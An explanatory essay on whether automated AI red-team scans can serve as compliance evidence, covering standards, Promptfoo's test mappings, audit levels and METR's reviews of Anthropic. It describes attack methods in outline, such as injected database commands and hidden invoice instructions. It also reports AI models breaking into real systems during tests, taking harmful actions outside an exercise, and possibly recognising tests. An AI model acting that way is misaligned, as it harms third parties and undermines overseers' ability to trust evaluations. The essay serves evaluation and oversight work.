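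Part of the difference probably comes from who chooses to be certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Organizations that volunteer for a security check may already be more careful than those that don't. Edelman found the opposite with TRUSTe, whose seal appealed to untrustworthy sites. In both cases, comparing certified and uncertified companies mixes the effect of the certificate with differences that existed before it.

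The insurance may also distort the figures. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) notes that many certification providers include insurance with the certificate, often for free. Organizations insured this way could make fewer claims because they are smaller than those that buy a policy, or because they forget they have one. The corresponding figure in a government review a year earlier was 80%, so taken literally, certified organizations went from making a fifth as many claims as others to making about a twelfth as many. Such a large change in a year probably has more to do with the data than with an improvement in the scheme.

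Still, selection would have to be very strong to account for a gap of 80% or 92% on its own, and basic protections plausibly stop many common attacks. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* summarizes an evaluation that found wider benefits, including better awareness of risks and further security improvements by certified organizations. Much of this evidence is self-reported. According to CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, 80% of those surveyed agreed that being certified can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and 69% thought that it had made them more competitive. The first answer is a fairly modest claim and doesn't cover determined attackers. As for the second, a certificate can make a company more competitive even if it prevents no attacks.

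The minister also said that organizations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer security incidents involving suppliers. The selection problem affects this evidence somewhat less, because some of the suppliers would not have applied if a customer hadn't insisted. But a customer that insists on certificates probably takes other precautions with its suppliers as well. A much better way to measure how much the certificate helps would be to track the same suppliers before and after a customer introduced the requirement, and compare them with similar suppliers that didn't face one.

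## Red-team scans as compliance evidence for AI systems

A customer that requires its AI suppliers to show evidence of safety may well receive a red-team report. Suppose a bank sells the insurer's policies and asks for proof that the claims assistant meets recognized standards. The insurer already has scan results, and some suites can organize them under the headings of a law or standard. Agent Security Index advises buyers to look for a tool whose results map to a framework their auditors know. The headings are useful to the bank only if the attacks test what the law or standard requires.

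### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to do adversarial testing on their general-purpose models if these pose a "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could do serious damage across the EU, for example to public health or security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these companies have had to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" since 2 August 2025, and must run and document adversarial tests that look for systemic risks.

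*Recital 114*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, allows companies to do this testing themselves or use independent external testers, as appropriate. It calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market and continuous assessment of risks afterwards, but sets no fixed interval.

An off-the-shelf scan could supply some of this evidence, but a default scan that mostly tests for insults and leaked system prompts would reveal little about systemic risks. The tools must also reflect the state of the art, although the clause doesn't specify how a company should demonstrate that. The best tool may not be on the market. GPT-Red far outperformed human red-teamers in OpenAI's own test, but OpenAI keeps it for internal use. The duty belongs to the model's provider, so the insurer can't fulfil it by scanning a claims assistant.

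The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* summarizes the part on measurement. Because the framework is voluntary, a company can decide who does the testing and how often, and the company can't fail the way a merchant can fail a card scan. A scan of the complete assistant could support several of the measures, but a scan of the bare model would not fully meet the measure that calls for tests in conditions similar to deployment. Measure 1.2 calls for companies to reassess regularly whether their metrics are appropriate. This is close to checking whether the tool works, and a good way to do that would be to plant known flaws and see whether the tool finds them.

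OWASP's practical red-teaming manual, released on October 20, takes teams through planning, reconnaissance, mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A suite on its default settings mainly covers exploitation and reporting. It usually won't test whether an attacker could keep a foothold in the system, or how much damage a successful attack would do to the business. A company that has only run a scan has therefore skipped much of the manual. OWASP also emphasizes reproducible findings, so a team whose suite generates new attacks each time should save every conversation.

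### AIUC-1 and the meaning of "third party"

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is much more like the card scheme. It has more than 50 safeguards. According to Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard, it involves quarterly third-party testing and annual certification.

Accredited firms assess the applicants. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had been accredited. The standards organization BSI audits applicants' policies, processes and controls. In October, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in a combined offering. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

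Two toolmakers give opposite impressions of whether the insurer could meet the testing requirement by running a suite itself. Aguardic, which sells controls for AI agents, lists the requirement, B001, as third-party adversarial testing "at defined intervals" and marks it as not covered by its own product. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, written by the developers of an open-source tool with 209 tests, says that the standard requires quarterly third-party testing and that the developers "built the open-source framework that does it".

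Aguardic's answer seems right. An insurer that downloads somebody else's software still chooses the settings and sees the results first, so the insurer is the tester. An outside assessor could use the same software and count as a third party.

The open-source tool's developers also claim to cover 100% of the standard's security area, but the four requirements they list for that area don't include B006. Aguardic describes B006 as ensuring that agents perform only authorized actions, which is the main concern with an assistant that can issue refunds.

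Aguardic's wording of B001 covers who tests and when, but not how good the attacks must be. The payment card industry, by contrast, requires a laboratory test of each scanning service, although passing that test did not guarantee a good scan.

### From a requirement to a test prompt

To fill in the NIST section of a compliance report, a suite needs a list that links each NIST requirement to some of the suite's attacks. One such requirement, Measure 2.7, is that companies evaluate and document an AI system's security and resilience. Promptfoo publishes its list, so anyone can look up which tests it uses for a requirement.

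Promptfoo links measure 2.7 to three plugins. One asks the application for help with cybercrime, another tries to make it run commands on its host computer, and the third tries to slip commands into its database. *Red Team Plugins* describes each plugin as a trained model. For the insurer, the database plugin might write a message that looks like a question about a claim but contains a database command. Promptfoo's example also adds jailbreak strategies, which rework the plugins' prompts.

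A clean result here would leave much of what the bank probably means by security untested. None of the three plugins is designed to hide instructions in a repair shop's invoice or obtain an improper refund. They also don't test resilience in the ordinary sense, such as whether the assistant recovers after an attack. The access-control plugins NVISO used belong to another measure, which Promptfoo labels privacy and data protection. NVISO's chatbot could therefore have passed measure 2.7 even though a user with access only to weather reports could get it to open a document.

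For some other requirements, the attacks are even less related to the rule. The table gives examples from the NIST list and Promptfoo's *EU AI Act* list.

| Requirement, as Promptfoo describes it | What the linked attacks test |
|---|---|
| NIST 1.2: regularly reassess metrics and risk controls | Unauthorized actions and false information |
| NIST 2.2: meet the requirements for evaluations involving human subjects | Leaks of personal data |
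| NIST 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | Harassment, hate and insults |
| NIST 3.1: have staff and documentation for tracking risks | Unauthorized actions and false information |
| EU Article 5: no social scoring | False information and unjustified assessments |
| EU Article 5: no live biometric identification in public for law enforcement, with exceptions | Leaks of personal data and other privacy violations |

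Several of these requirements are about the company, and a chatbot's replies can't show whether the company employs anyone to track risks. Measure 1.2 is the oddest case, because it concerns the quality of the tests, and the suite addresses it by running more of the same tests. The fairness attacks are closer to their requirement, but an assistant could refuse every request for an insult and still pay smaller refunds to customers with foreign names.

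The European examples have a different problem, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI however well the system resists attacks. A system that scored citizens on their behavior could pass the social-scoring tests if its statements were accurate and it didn't overstate its confidence. Promptfoo also uses the same three plugins to test live biometric identification, which is mostly banned, and biometric systems that the Act allows under strict conditions. A regulator can't tell from a pass which kind of system the company is running.

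Promptfoo tells users that the EU AI Act also requires documentation, human oversight and quality management. On its NIST page, it recommends combining scans with governance and manual review. But Promptfoo describes its full set of EU AI Act plugins as "complete EU AI Act compliance testing", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a complete test of compliance.

### What a "compliant" mark rests on

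The suite then has to turn the attack results into a mark for each requirement. *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, the documentation for another tool, describes a simple method that marks each requirement PASS or FAIL based on the results of its plugins.

Promptfoo's NIST list shows how misleading the total can be. The list links 20 measures to 19 of Promptfoo's 157 plugins, and one plugin, which looks for unauthorized actions, appears under 13 of the measures. Under a strict version of this rule, a measure passes only if all its plugins pass. A system that failed only the unauthorized-actions plugin would then pass 7 of the 20 measures (35%), and fixing that one failure could raise the score to 100%.

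A different system might fail only the three access-control plugins, because any customer can open any other customer's file. Those plugins all appear under the same measure, so the system would pass 19 of 20 measures (95%). A bank comparing 35% with 95% would choose the second system, even if the first system's worst failure was offering to book an appointment without permission.

A scan can also test very little of what a broad heading covers. The same documentation lists only one threat under OWASP's agentic framework, poisoning an agent's memory, so a pass under that heading would not show whether the agent misuses its tools.

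The mark also depends on how many successful attacks the suite tolerates. If it allowed up to 10%, NVISO's chatbot would have passed on access control at first, with 93% of attacks resisted, and failed once the consultant corrected the grader's mistake on one reply, which lowered the figure to 87%. Someone who saw only the mark could not tell that it depended on that reply.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

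Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

The September accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. Each company has until December 31 to set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that minimum internal standards for safety controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing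 their work.

The order of these dates is awkward because a company could hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards exist. The standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, an auditor may only be able to report whether a company met its own.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope that excludes the main risks. These concerns are reasonable, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it.

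The payment card industry already has rules on most of these points, but merchants still obtained certificates for unsafe shops. Rules about qualifications would help exclude incompetent auditors, but would do less about a competent auditor that wants to keep its client.

### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the failures

The table compares the incentives in a card scan, the insurer's own scan and an audit under the accord.

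| | Card security scan | The insurer's own scan | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The merchant | The insurer | Presumably the AI company |
| Who chooses the tester or tool? | The merchant, from an approved list | The insurer, from any suite | The AI company |
| Who sets the scope? | The merchant and the vendor | The insurer | The accord leaves this open |
| Who sees the failures? | The merchant and the vendor | The insurer | The auditor, the company and its board committee |
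| What can a false pass cost? | Card companies may fine the merchant after a breach | Depends on the law and the insurer's contracts | The accord is voluntary |

The insurer's own scan is subject to the least oversight. The company can rerun the suite until it gets a result it likes, without telling anyone outside how many runs it took. Suppose a safe assistant has a 90% chance of passing a scan and an unsafe one has a 30% chance. If the bank initially thinks the two are equally likely, a pass on a single scan, with no hidden reruns, raises its confidence that the assistant is safe from 50% to 75% (0.9 / 1.2).

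But if the insurer can run the scan up to five times and show the bank only a pass, an unsafe assistant has an 83% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7^5), assuming the runs are independent. A safe one will almost always pass at least once, so a pass should raise the bank's confidence only to about 55%. With a fixed list of attacks, the runs would be less independent, so repeating them would help an unsafe assistant less, but the insurer could change the settings between runs.

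An outside tester makes this harder, as long as the company can't discard a bad report and hire someone else. AIUC hopes that insurance will also improve the tester's incentives. The summary of *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, argues that insurance-backed testing gives the tester "skin in the game". The scanning vendors in the card scheme seem to have had very little at stake.

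This is probably the most promising difference from the card scheme, but it depends on who bears the losses. If one firm tests an agent and another pays the claims, the tester has a stake only if it loses money or its accreditation when its judgments prove wrong. An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge a higher premium, so a policy isn't a sign that the agent is safe. Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim.

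The company that uses the AI system bears most of the legal risk. According to Promptfoo, breaking the EU's rules for high-risk systems can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and giving the authorities incorrect information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. A company that passed off a scan as proof of compliance could therefore increase its legal risk. Toolmakers are unlikely to volunteer to share the cost of any fines. Microsoft, for example, states that its hosted scanner doesn't guarantee compliance.

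Companies that sell certificates also face some legal risk, at least if they mislead the public. The FTC acted against ControlScan and TRUSTe for misleading consumers with their seals, and it could plausibly do the same to a seller of meaningless AI certificates. But both cases came after shoppers had relied on the seals for years.

### A model developer that owns the testing tool

Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, which plans to maintain it as a separate tool. When it announced the purchase, OpenAI said it would also build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents. Frontier would include automated red teaming and reports that help customers meet compliance expectations. The insurer could then rent a model from OpenAI, build its assistant on OpenAI's platform, test it with OpenAI's suite and send the bank a report written by OpenAI's software.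 OpenAI also has a guide for moving from its own Evals tool to Promptfoo.

One good reason to build testing into such a platform is that more agents will get tested than if developers have to run an independent suite. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer*, a company newsletter, argues that most teams skip red teaming because it happens outside the software they normally work in.

The worry is that OpenAI now has an interest in the results and could influence them without rigging anything. Its staff could put less effort into attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models, or choose default settings that favor those models. By 2017, the payment card industry had prohibited scanning vendors from scanning companies they owned. According to TinyFish's *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, OpenAI has announced no comparable separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform.

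The main safeguards are Webster and D'Angelo's promises to keep Promptfoo open source and to keep supporting other companies' models. Open code lets outsiders notice suspicious changes and continue with their own copy if they have to. But the plugins are trained models, so nobody can predict from the code exactly which attacks they will write, although users can read the prompts after a scan.

Promptfoo's future publications may be a better sign of its independence. Before the sale, D'Angelo reported that some attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 61% or more of the time. If Promptfoo keeps publishing such results about OpenAI's new models, customers will have some reason to trust it. Customers can also cheaply run a second suite on the same assistant, but garak belongs to NVIDIA and PyRIT to Microsoft, which also sell AI products.

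### Theater or a useful floor?

Defenders of scans as compliance evidence tend to compare them with paperwork. Airia's *AI red teaming and compliance* argues that policy documents show only a company's intentions, while red-team findings, repairs and repeat tests show that it acted on them. Airia sells a platform that produces such records and automatically maps them to legal and other frameworks. The comparison is still fair, because a policy that forbids improper refunds won't reveal that the assistant issues them.

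Airia's argument is strongest when a scan has found something. If the insurer's records list ten flaws, ten repairs and ten successful retests, the bank has good evidence that the assistant is safer than it was. A clean first scan gives the bank no repairs to check, and it could mean that the attacks were weak. Yet many buyers would probably prefer the supplier with the clean report, which gives suppliers a reason to choose weak attacks. Requiring scans could then produce the theater that critics complain about, even if the tools are useful.

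Critics such as Desai also worry that customers might mistake the limited findings behind a pass for a broader endorsement of the system. The way certification is sold makes this more likely. BSI tells companies that AIUC certification helps to show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real business use. That is close to claiming that a system is safe against determined attackers, which is the hardest claim for a test to support.

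Much of the disagreement is over what companies would do if a scan didn't count as evidence. Suppose 80 out of 100 companies would do no adversarial testing, and the other 20 would hire a human red team that finds 90% of serious flaws. If each company has the same number of serious flaws, testing finds 18% of the total. If customers then begin to accept a scan that finds 50%, and all 100 companies use it instead, testing finds 50% of the total, so even a mediocre scan is a large improvement.

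The result can reverse if the 20 careful companies run the most dangerous systems. If each of their flaws does ten times as much damage as a flaw elsewhere, the human red teams find flaws responsible for 64% of the potential damage (180 / 280). If every company switches to scans, the share falls to 50%. If the 20 companies keep their red teams and the other 80 run scans, the share rises to 79% (220 / 280).

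## Deciding what a scan report can support

The bank that sells the insurer's policies has asked for proof that the claims assistant is safe, and the insurer has sent its scan report. The cover letter reads, "Our assistant passed 98% of red-team tests, so nobody can manipulate it into paying an improper refund." That sentence overstates the result, but a busy bank might well accept it. With a few requests to the insurer and a day of reading, the bank's assessor should be able to replace it with a claim that the evidence supports, without running a scan.

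### Matching the report to a claim

A scan might support claims that a system has not got worse, resists known attacks, is safer than another system, or is safe against determined attackers. The insurer sent the results of one scan of one version of the assistant. Without a second scan for comparison, the report can't show that the assistant has not got worse or is safer than another system.

The 98% result covers known attacks, but "nobody can manipulate it" is a claim about determined attackers. The assessor's main job is to find out whether anything in the report justifies drawing that conclusion from that result.

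### Scope and versions

A scan report should include the date of the scan, the versions of the suite and the model, the filters and tools that were on, and the number and type of attacks. The insurer correctly scanned the complete assistant but left the attacks on their default settings, so all of them were single messages in English. The relevant result for the claim in the letter is 0 out of 100 refund attacks, not the 98%.

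The live assistant may also differ from the one the insurer scanned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for the companies that build the most advanced models. They warn auditors that even a different routing rule can make a test unrepresentative of the live product. For example, if the insurer sends some customers to a cheaper model at busy times, it has two assistants and may have scanned only one. The assessor can ask for the settings from the day of the scan and the current ones, and compare them. The assessor can also ask how many scans the insurer ran before the one it sent.

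### Error rates, planted flaws and transcripts

The assessor should next ask how often the grader misses successful attacks and how often it raises false alarms, because estimating the true success rate requires both figures. Many suppliers won't know them. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly, and more than half of those 18 used language models as graders. Their documentation did not discuss how reliable the graders were, and none of the tools had built-in support for human scoring. Garak and PyRIT now report how reliable some of their graders are.

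The insurer has a good answer, because its team read all 600 replies and confirmed that exactly 12 attacks worked, none of them for a refund. Its planted-flaw test was less favorable, since on the scan's settings the suite found 11 of the 20 planted flaws and none of the five multi-turn ones. The insurer deserves some credit for sharing this result, as few suppliers will have run such a test.

So far the assessor has relied on the insurer's word. The raw transcripts, unlike a summary score, let the assessor check directly. Reading the 100 refund conversations would take perhaps two hours. The assessor should look for attacks that could never have worked, errors or timeouts counted as passes, and replies that promise money. If the scan is much larger, the assessor, not the supplier, should pick a random sample to read.

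The insurer may reasonably refuse to email the 12 successful prompts, because they are working attacks, but it could show them to the assessor in its office. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Just preparing records for an outsider can also reveal problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. It had found them by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI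 models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### The attacker and the expiry date

The insurer's suite sent the same prompts regardless of how the assistant replied, so the scan involved no adaptive attacker. If a supplier says its scan used one, the assessor should ask how many tries the attacker had at each goal, what information it had about the system's defenses, and how many planted flaws it found. An attacker with five tries and no information about the refund rules may be little better than a fixed list of prompts.

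Even an accurate report goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, which can happen within days or weeks. They also suggest matching how often auditors check something to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review slow-moving things such as a company's management periodically, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behavior continuously.

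The bank could let the insurer's report expire three months after the scan. No research supports that exact interval. It is the one the payment card industry uses, and here it would mainly guard against changes that nobody noticed. Known changes matter more, and any of these should end the report's validity at once:

- a new model, or a new version of the same one
- a change to the system prompt, the filters or the refund limits
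- a new tool, or a new kind of document that the assistant can read
- a real case in which somebody obtains an improper refund

A newly published type of attack should also lead to a new scan, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Rerunning the same 600 prompts is an easy and useful start after a change of model, but it isn't enough after a tool is added, because none of the old prompts tests for misuse of the new tool.

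### The verdict on the insurer's report

The report supports a narrow claim about known attacks, and the insurer could truthfully write:

"In October 2026, a ready-made suite on its default settings sent our assistant 100 single messages in English, each once, and the assistant paid no improper refund in response. We have not tested longer conversations, uploaded invoices or attackers who adapt."

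The insurer can also use the scan as a baseline. Running the same prompts on the assistant's next version will give good evidence about whether it has got worse. The scan provides no evidence that the assistant is safer than a competitor's.

The scan doesn't support the claim in the cover letter. Even attacks like those in the scan could plausibly succeed up to 3% of the time, and a scan with these settings missed every planted flaw that took a conversation to expose. The bank shouldn't reject the assistant because 12 attacks worked, but it should ask what the insurer repaired and whether the repairs passed a new test.

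If the bank can ask for only one more test, it should ask the insurer to bypass the language model and send improper refunds to a test copy of the real payment software. In an afternoon, a developer could try a payment above the policy's limit, a second payment for the same window, a payment on a stranger's policy and a few others. This tests what the payment software would do if an attacker had completely fooled the assistant.

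If the software blocks these payments, no attacker can use those routes. If it allows them, the insurer should add limits before paying for more scans. The test doesn't cover a customer who lies about a broken window and claims an amount the policy allows, but insurers faced that kind of fraud long before they used AI.

A scan with longer conversations would cost more and be less conclusive. Even with multi-turn attacks switched on, the suite missed three of the five planted multi-turn flaws. If the chance of such a flaw was 50% before the scan, a clean result would lower it only to about 38%.

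### What else each claim needs

| Claim | What a scan contributes | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system has not got worse | Most of the evidence, if the same prompts run often enough on both versions | Monitoring in use, for failures the saved prompts don't cover; incident reports, as a source of new prompts |
| It resists known attacks | A success rate for each named attack | Experts to check the attacks and the grading; incident reports from other companies, to keep the list current |
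| It is safer than another system | A fair comparison, but only for the attacks in the scan | Experts who spend equal time attacking both; a comparison of their design limits and past incidents |
| It is safe against determined attackers | Proof of a weakness if an attack works, but weak evidence if none does | Experts who adapt; design limits on what the system may do; monitoring for repeated attempts; incident reporting that leads to quick repairs |

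Even companies with good tools look for outside experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts. For a refund assistant, the most useful expert might be an experienced fraud investigator with no jailbreaking experience.

### How a safety case would use the scan

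A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Its author starts with a precise safety claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. Engineers already use safety cases for other safety-critical systems.

Suppose the insurer wants to show that improper refunds will cost it less than $50,000 next year. Its safety case could rest on three smaller claims:

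1. The assistant can't pay more than $500 without a person's approval. The evidence is the test of the payment software.
2. People will make at most 2,000 attempts. The evidence is the website's logs and a lock on accounts with repeated rejections.
3. At most 3% of attempts will succeed. The evidence is the scan.

If all three are true, the loss is at most 2,000 × 0.03 × $500 = $30,000, and the insurer has met its target.

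The third claim is the weak one, because the scan tested only single messages. If half of the attempts are longer conversations and 20% of those succeed, they would cost 1,000 × 0.2 × $500 = $100,000, and the single messages could add another $15,000. The insurer could pay for better tests of long conversations, or it could lower the limit to $200. With the lower limit, the loss would be at most $46,000 at the same success rates. Staff would have to approve more refunds, but the safety case would no longer depend on the assistant being hard to fool.

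AI developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four smaller claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. In each of the four, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

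Several pieces of moderate evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. If the insurer's scan and its human testers both used a dummy payment system that behaved differently from the real one, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

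### AVERI's four levels of assurance

An assessor also needs to know how much of an argument depends on trusting the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and in *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a US non-profit think tank working to make outside audits of advanced AI effective and universal. The costs below are rough estimates.

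| Level | Time and access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, plus internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
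| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels perhaps in 2027, if companies and funders invested enough. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

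A ready-made scan would be only part of an AAL-1 audit, in which outsiders also run private tests, do some red teaming of their own and interview key staff. The insurer chose and ran its own tests, so its report doesn't meet even that level. A $300,000 audit would be excessive for a refund assistant, but the bank could apply the same principle at much lower cost by writing 50 refund attacks, not showing them to the insurer beforehand, and watching the insurer's staff run them.

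### Risks that prompt scans are not built to find

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Red-team scans mainly test for misuse. They can't show whether a thief could get into the insurer's customer database with a stolen staff password, or whether people are becoming dependent on a chatbot.

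They are also a poor way to look for hidden misaligned aims. Attack prompts are designed to provoke misbehavior, but a model with an aim of its own can misbehave unprovoked, and it might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose the insurer had trained its assistant on customer ratings, and the assistant had learned to be generous to anyone who seemed likely to complain. It could refuse every attack in the scan and still overpay thousands of ordinary customers. Each refund might look defensible, so the insurer would probably have to compare refunds across many similar claims to notice the overpayments.

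Models have already done serious harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier break-ins partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A list of jailbreaks would not test for either tendency.

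Better tests for such risks are at an early stage. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at those tests.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

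METR's reviews of Anthropic show how hard it is to rule out such risks, even for specialists with far more information than the bank has. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

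Limited capability is a good reason to think a system is safe, as is a $200 refund limit, but unlike the refund limit, it disappears as models improve.

That review was relatively light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for going further by giving outside evaluators the access an employee has, because many risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team this kind of access.

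In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators had much deeper access for this study. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

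Deep access did not remove the uncertainty in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other AI developers. Outsiders could therefore read METR's main conclusions but had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgment.
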